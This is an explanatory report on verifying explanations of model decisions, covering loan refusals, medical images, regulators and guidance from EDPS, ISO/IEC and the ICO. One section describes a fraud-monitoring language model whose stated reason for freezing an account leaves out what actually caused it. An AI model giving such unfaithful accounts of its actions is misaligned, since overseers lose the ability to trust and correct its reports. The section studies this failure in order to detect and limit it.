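A more basic obstacle to proving that a letter names the true cause is that the claim has no agreed formal definition. Young cites Tanneru and colleagues, who argue that faithful written reasoning is inherently hard to achieve and to verify. The bank can make its letters easier to check by including a definite prediction, such as "with no late payments and £8,000 of debt, we would have approved this application". Running the model once more with those figures, and with the manager's note still in the file, would have shown that this prediction was false.

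## Which should you use: a robust explainer, verification, both or neither?

The choice depends on who might want the explanation to mislead, what the verifier can see, and how people will use the explanation. An honest provider facing doctored inputs needs a robust explainer. If people have reason to distrust the provider, they need verification, either by someone who holds the model's weights or through cryptographic proofs combined with limits on the model. High-stakes decisions that involve both risks need both methods. If neither method is possible, the verifier should test the model's decisions directly or require a model simple enough to read.

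### A decision table

| Who may be dishonest | What the verifier can see | What the explanation is for | Use | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything | Debugging or exploring data | Neither: an ordinary explainer and a fidelity test | A wrong lead costs an engineer some time, and rerunning the model exposes it. |
| People who supply inputs | Everything, because the provider checks its own model | Any decision that relies on the explanation | A robust explainer | The explanation of a doctored input can be true of the model, so verification would pass it. |
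| The provider | The weights and some real decisions | An audit or a customer's challenge | Verification | The weights allow tests and proofs of fidelity, and the real decisions show whether these are the right weights. |
| The provider | Outputs, a published commitment and proofs | A customer's challenge | Proofs of computation, plus limits on the model | The proofs show that the provider ran the agreed explainer, and the limits let its output tell the customer something. |
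| The provider | Answers to chosen queries | Finding discrimination | Neither: test decisions | Pairs of applications that differ only in sex can expose discrimination, whatever the provider writes about it. |
| The provider | One decision and its explanation | A customer's challenge | Neither: an interpretable model, or a regulator with more access | One person can't check a secret model, but she can add up a published scorecard. |
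| The provider and people who supply inputs | The weights or proofs | A high-stakes decision | Both | Each remedy misses the adversary that the other one covers. |

If it is unclear whether to distrust the provider, the answer depends on what it stands to lose. A bank that expects customers to use its explanations in complaints belongs in the "provider" rows even if it has never lied, because it can still choose among many defensible explanations.

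The limits on the model matter as much as the proofs. Günther and colleagues showed that the common explanations are informative only if the recipient knows the model is simple enough. Clearer wording or a better chart can't supply that knowledge. The limit also has to be tight. A tree of depth 5, for example, has at most 32 leaves, far fewer than a tree of depth 20 can have.

Using a robust explainer and verification together requires a more complicated proof. If the explainer averages over 50 noisy copies of an application, the proof has to cover all 50. The proof system must also stop the bank from redrawing the noise until it gets an explanation it likes, as ExpProof does for LIME. Training the model to have stable explanations would avoid much of this, because the bank would only have to prove that it computed one ordinary gradient correctly.

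### Testing decisions instead of explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that checking a distrusted provider's explanations is largely a waste of effort. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner has to run the model on inputs she chooses, and if she can do that, she no longer needs the explanation. If she suspects a bank of discriminating by sex, she can change the recorded sex on a set of applications and count how many decisions change, or compare approval rates on records she collected herself. The bank chose the explanation, perhaps to hide discrimination, but it doesn't control these tests.

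They don't think full access makes the explanations trustworthy. An examiner who reads the code can rule out outright fakery, but not the possibility that someone picked a convenient explanation from several defensible ones. They advise her to run her own tests even with full access. They don't claim that queries can settle every legal question about a model, and they leave open which ones queries can settle.

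An auditor needs far fewer queries to expose a feature that changes 1% of decisions than to check the precision of a single anchor.

The best argument for using explanations is that truthful ones can show an auditor where to look. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, auditors with explanations needed far fewer queries than random testing did to find that a decision tree used sex. This depends on the provider being honest, but the bank could be required to prove cryptographically that its committed tree produced each decision path. The auditor could then rely on the paths. A path also shows exactly how the tree reached its decision, whereas a LIME explanation can be a poor approximation even when its proof is valid. Needing fewer queries would matter most if the bank limited them, since even random testing is no burden for a regulator with automated access.

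To run direct tests, an auditor also needs to know which features to test. For a loan model with 20 features, the auditor can test them all, which takes 6,000 pairs of applications at 300 pairs per feature. Testing every combination of two features takes another 57,000. An X-ray has no such list of features. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a lung-cancer model that relies on pen markings on the images. If a heat map highlighted the marked corner of an X-ray, an auditor could think to erase the mark and rerun the model. The map doesn't have to be reliable for this, because the rerun would expose a false lead.

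Some questions about a model can't be answered by querying it, however many queries are allowed. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Reliance on sex is testable in this sense, but how the bank trained the model isn't, because two banks could reach the same weights, one by following the agreed procedure and the other by rewarding harmless-looking explanations.

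Bordt and colleagues' argument therefore holds for an examiner looking for discrimination in a loan model. It is weaker for a refused applicant who wants to know whether a clerical error caused the refusal. She can't learn that from a general test of the model, so somebody has to check the letter she received. The easiest way is to correct the figure given in the letter as the reason for the refusal and run the model again, which is also a test, but of a single decision.

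### Models that people can read

Günther and colleagues start from an informal conjecture that explanations of individual decisions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. They prove one version of it for tabular data. If the conjecture holds in general, a bank gains little by building a complicated model and then explaining it, at least when the explanations must be reliable.

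An interpretable model lets a customer check her result on her own. If the bank publishes its scorecard and shows the refused applicant the figures it holds about her, she can add up her 570 points and see that she is 30 short. Suppose the bank secretly uses another model that disagrees with the published scorecard on 5% of decisions. If 60 randomly chosen customers check their own results, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds a contradiction. By comparison, checking an anchor that covers 8% of applicants took a pool of about 10,800.

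Publishing the model isn't enough if nobody can understand it. ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models that people can understand from their structure or content. It notes that models with millions of parameters usually don't qualify. A scorecard with 20 weights does, and an additive model with 20 curves probably does too.

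The bank may lose some accuracy. The linear model that Bordt and colleagues trained on diabetes data was three percentage points less accurate than their random forest, and a gap that size could cost a lender a lot of money. Competitors could copy the scorecard, and applicants could learn to game it. The bank still chooses which scorecard to publish, and a readable model can discriminate through postcodes, although everyone would see their weight in the model.

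Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give the provider any discretion has to forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect these to be harder to manipulate but say that this still needs research. For a loan model with 20 features, a bank should probably have to show what it would lose by using an interpretable model before it asks customers to accept a black-box one.

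### A hospital's image classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and shows radiologists each result with a heat map of the regions that influenced it. *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor (EDPS), gives nearly the same example. It suggests LIME for the heat map and describes the map as a way for radiologists to understand the model's reasoning. The hospital should test that claim before its radiologists rely on it.

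This is largely a cooperative setting, so the main danger comes from the images. They may come from outside clinics with different scanners and markings, and occasionally from someone with a reason to tamper with them. A robust explainer is therefore the suitable choice according to the table.

No available certificate covers every change too small to see, and a map that is easy to certify may still point to the wrong part of the image. The hospital should therefore choose an explainer by how well it locates known findings, then search for small changes to its own images that move the map. RISE did best overall in tests by Anani and colleagues, but it may be too slow for routine use.

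For medical and image models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends running several explainers in parallel and involving medical experts in the evaluation. It also warns that an all-black image is almost always the wrong neutral reference. On an X-ray, for example, black isn't neutral because it indicates air.

Even a faithful map describes the model, not the patient. Günther and colleagues warn that a doctor may think SHAP scores show what would happen if she treated the highlighted factor. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that has a patient's age and blood pressure but no record of smoking. If smoking caused the patient's disease, the explanation might still attribute it to age. The hospital can use the map to decide where to look again, but it would need medical evidence to choose a treatment.

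If the hospital buys the model from a supplier it doesn't trust, it also needs verification. It should ask for the weights, or at least run the model on X-rays that the supplier has never seen.

### The refused loan

The applicant with 570 points has only the bank's decision and a letter, and the bank knows she may use the letter against it. She can check by herself that the letter states her income and late payments correctly, but not that those facts explain the refusal. A published scorecard would solve most of her problem.

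If the bank insists on a more complicated model, it should publish a commitment to the weights, limit the model's complexity and attach a proof to each explanation. The letter should also contain a definite prediction that the bank has already tested, so that a regulator can later rerun a sample of these predictions.

The same bank may also need a robust explainer to protect its own staff, who look at explanations of approvals. A broker might alter an application so that the explanation makes the approval look routine. Verification has a different purpose, which is to protect the customer from the bank. A bank that doesn't use explanations to review approvals can skip the robust explainer.

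### A regulator with the weights

A regulator that receives model weights from a bank should first check whether the bank uses them. It can collect applications and decisions directly from 300 customers, so the bank can't pick the cases. It can then run the applications through the model. If all 300 decisions match, the regulator can be 95% confident that the bank's real decisions differ from the model's less than 1% of the time.

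Next, the regulator should test decisions, starting with pairs of applications that differ only in sex or ethnicity. Because it has the model on its own computers, it can run as many pairs as it wants without revealing its suspicions to the bank. It can then check the letters. Recomputing SHAP for 300 customers would take about 50 minutes at the speed Hwang and colleagues reported, while 300 formal proofs for one type of additive model would take 18 hours, so the regulator may prefer to keep proofs for disputed cases.

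A certificate against small changes to an application adds little here, because the regulator chooses its own inputs. But if the bank built its model to fool LIME or SHAP, a filter for suspicious artificial inputs can repair much of the damage to the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer developed this filter as part of the work on robust explainers.

### A language model that gives reasons for its actions

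Suppose a language model watches for fraud at the bank. It freezes a customer's account and writes, "I froze the account because of three large transfers to a new payee." The transfers are in the record, so the reason looks sound. But the model had also read an email from a stranger accusing the customer of fraud.

The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not it had any effect. The three transfers may be a good justification without being the rationale. Young found that models often leave out something that changed their answer, so staff shouldn't approve an action just because the stated reason is convincing.

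Neither a robust explainer nor verification can guarantee that a written reason names the true cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also treats attribution for large language models as an open problem, partly because researchers haven't agreed whether the output to explain is the next word, the whole text or the correctness of the answer.

An action avoids that difficulty, because the model either freezes the account or doesn't. The bank can rerun the case in a copy of its system, with and without the email. If the model freezes the account in 18 of 20 runs with the email and 3 of 20 without it, the email had a large effect, whatever the model wrote. The bank needs repeated runs because a language model can act differently on the same input.

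The bank should also limit the harm a false explanation can do. Ordinary software can block a freeze unless the transfers meet a fixed rule, and a person can review any action that is hard to undo. These controls apply to the action, so they work even when the explanation is wrong.

### A protocol before deployment

The protocol below is for the bank's loan model. Evidence supports some of the steps, while others depend mainly on judgement.

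| Step | What the bank does | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Writes down what each explanation asserts about the model | Judgement, though evidence shows that metrics conflict when the claim is vague |
| 2. Name the adversary | For example, a broker who knows the explainer and can alter two fields | Judgement |
| 3. Compare with a trivial explanation | Scores real explanations against shuffled ones, all zeros, and "your income was too low" for everyone | Evidence: some metrics failed to detect shuffled explanations |
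| 4. Test fidelity | Tests 3,000 random applicants, with at least 300 from each group of concern | Evidence for the sample sizes, judgement for the pass mark |
| 5. Search for the worst case | Looks for alterations that change the top reasons, using everything the adversary knows | Evidence that weak searches miss failures, judgement about when to stop |
| 6. Verify a sample | Has an independent team recompute or prove 300 draft explanations | Evidence: most explanations that relied on dense sampling failed a formal check |
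| 7. Record the results | Keeps the model version, settings, reference data, random seeds and all failures | Evidence that auditors struggle to detect selective choices afterwards |
| 8. Repeat after each update | Runs steps 3 to 7 on the new model | Mostly judgement, with some evidence that similar models have different explanations |

The claim comes first because it determines the test, and the use of the explanation determines the claim.

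| Use | Claim to test | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an error in the file | Correcting this figure would change the score | Correct it and rerun the model |
| Deciding what to change | With these changes, the bank would approve | Run the changed application |
| Knowing what won't help | No other change within this range leads to approval | A formal proof, or every combination if there are few |
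| Finding discrimination | Sex makes no difference to decisions | Matched pairs of applications, without explanations |
| Debugging | This feature deserves a closer look | Change the feature and rerun the model |

The comparison with trivial explanations comes before the main fidelity test because it takes little work and may rule out the metric. If "your income was too low" scores almost as well as the real explanations, the bank needs a different test, and running the same one on 3,000 more applicants won't fix the problem.

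The bank has to name the adversary before the search because the search needs a target. Chen and colleagues found that searching for the largest change in scores can miss changes that displace the top features. A bank that sends customers its top reasons should search for the changes that displace them. There is no rule for how long to search, and failing to find such a change doesn't prove that none exists. The bank could use as much computing time for the search as for the fidelity test, and report both the time and the worst result.

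If the explainer fails the fidelity test, the bank can try another explainer or simplify the model. It should then repeat the test on new applicants with the same pass mark.

Model updates affect customers as well as auditors. A counterfactual that works for one model often fails for another, so if the bank changes its model, it may still refuse an applicant who has spent a year clearing her late payments. The bank could rerun its recent counterfactuals after every update to see how many still hold, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

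Staff time will probably cost more than computing time, especially for agreeing on the claim, choosing the adversary and finding an independent team.

### The 2026 checklist and official guidance

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that every study using feature attributions should report. Seven specify the calculation: the model and its output, what counts as a feature, the reference data, the meaning of a missing feature, the sampling design, the mathematical properties, and the approximation error with its random seeds. The other three concern evidence: a sanity check, such as model randomisation; at least one fidelity metric and one stability metric; and the known failure modes that apply. The survey presents the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

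The checklist would expose many of the choices that a provider can exploit, because anyone completing it reports the settings that change an explanation, but it doesn't require a search for the worst case. One accepted stability metric is the most an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a tester can estimate this from random changes, which may miss what a deliberate search would find. The checklist includes adversarial manipulation as a failure mode, so a careful study would mention the risk but wouldn't have to measure it.

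The survey's own example report falls short. It describes SHAP on a credit-risk model with 14 features and gives an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise, but it omits the stability metric that the checklist requires. The infidelity figure also means little without a trivial baseline for comparison. The model is a set of decision trees, whose output may hardly change under small noise, so an explanation that scores every feature zero might do just as well. The only failure mode the report lists is the correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

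Official guidance is less specific about tests. The EDPS guidance calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non", meaning that an institution can't meet its data-protection duties without them. It suggests documentation, considering techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and statistical analysis of the system's outputs to address the risk of an unexplainable system. None of these tests whether the explanations are true or whether someone could manipulate them, so an institution could follow the advice by using LIME on a model that makes LIME's explanations misleading.

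In September 2025, ISO/IEC published its specification, which is meant to describe explanation methods and advise on when they apply. The March draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes an explanation leads to, which is close to the local-agreement test. The draft also includes a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. An informative annex, which sets no requirements, lists concerns including excessive persuasion, security and privacy.

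In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is rewriting its advice after a change in the law. Its consultation on the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), closed on 29 May 2026. The draft covers decisions with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. Its chapters on safeguards deal with giving people information, letting them make representations, human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but nothing in its contents list concerns testing an explanation. The older *Explaining AI in practice*, from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, covers supplementary tools for explaining black-box models, but as good practice rather than a statutory code.

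| Document | Status | Tests of explanations | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | Researchers' proposal, 2026 | A sanity check, a fidelity metric and a stability metric | A failure mode to report, with no required search |
| EDPS | Guidance for EU institutions, 2025 | None among its three measures for explainability | None among the same measures |
| ISO/IEC | Technical specification, 2025 | A clause on evaluation in the March draft | Security and persuasion among the concerns in an annex |
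| ICO | Draft guidance, 2026 | None in the contents list | None in the contents list |

More detailed rules may follow. On 21 April 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which sees EU regulators moving towards more detailed expectations. The ICO's draft will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law. If the code required providers to name a likely adversary and report the worst explanation they could find, a refused applicant could ask a court to examine both the choice of adversary and the reported explanation.
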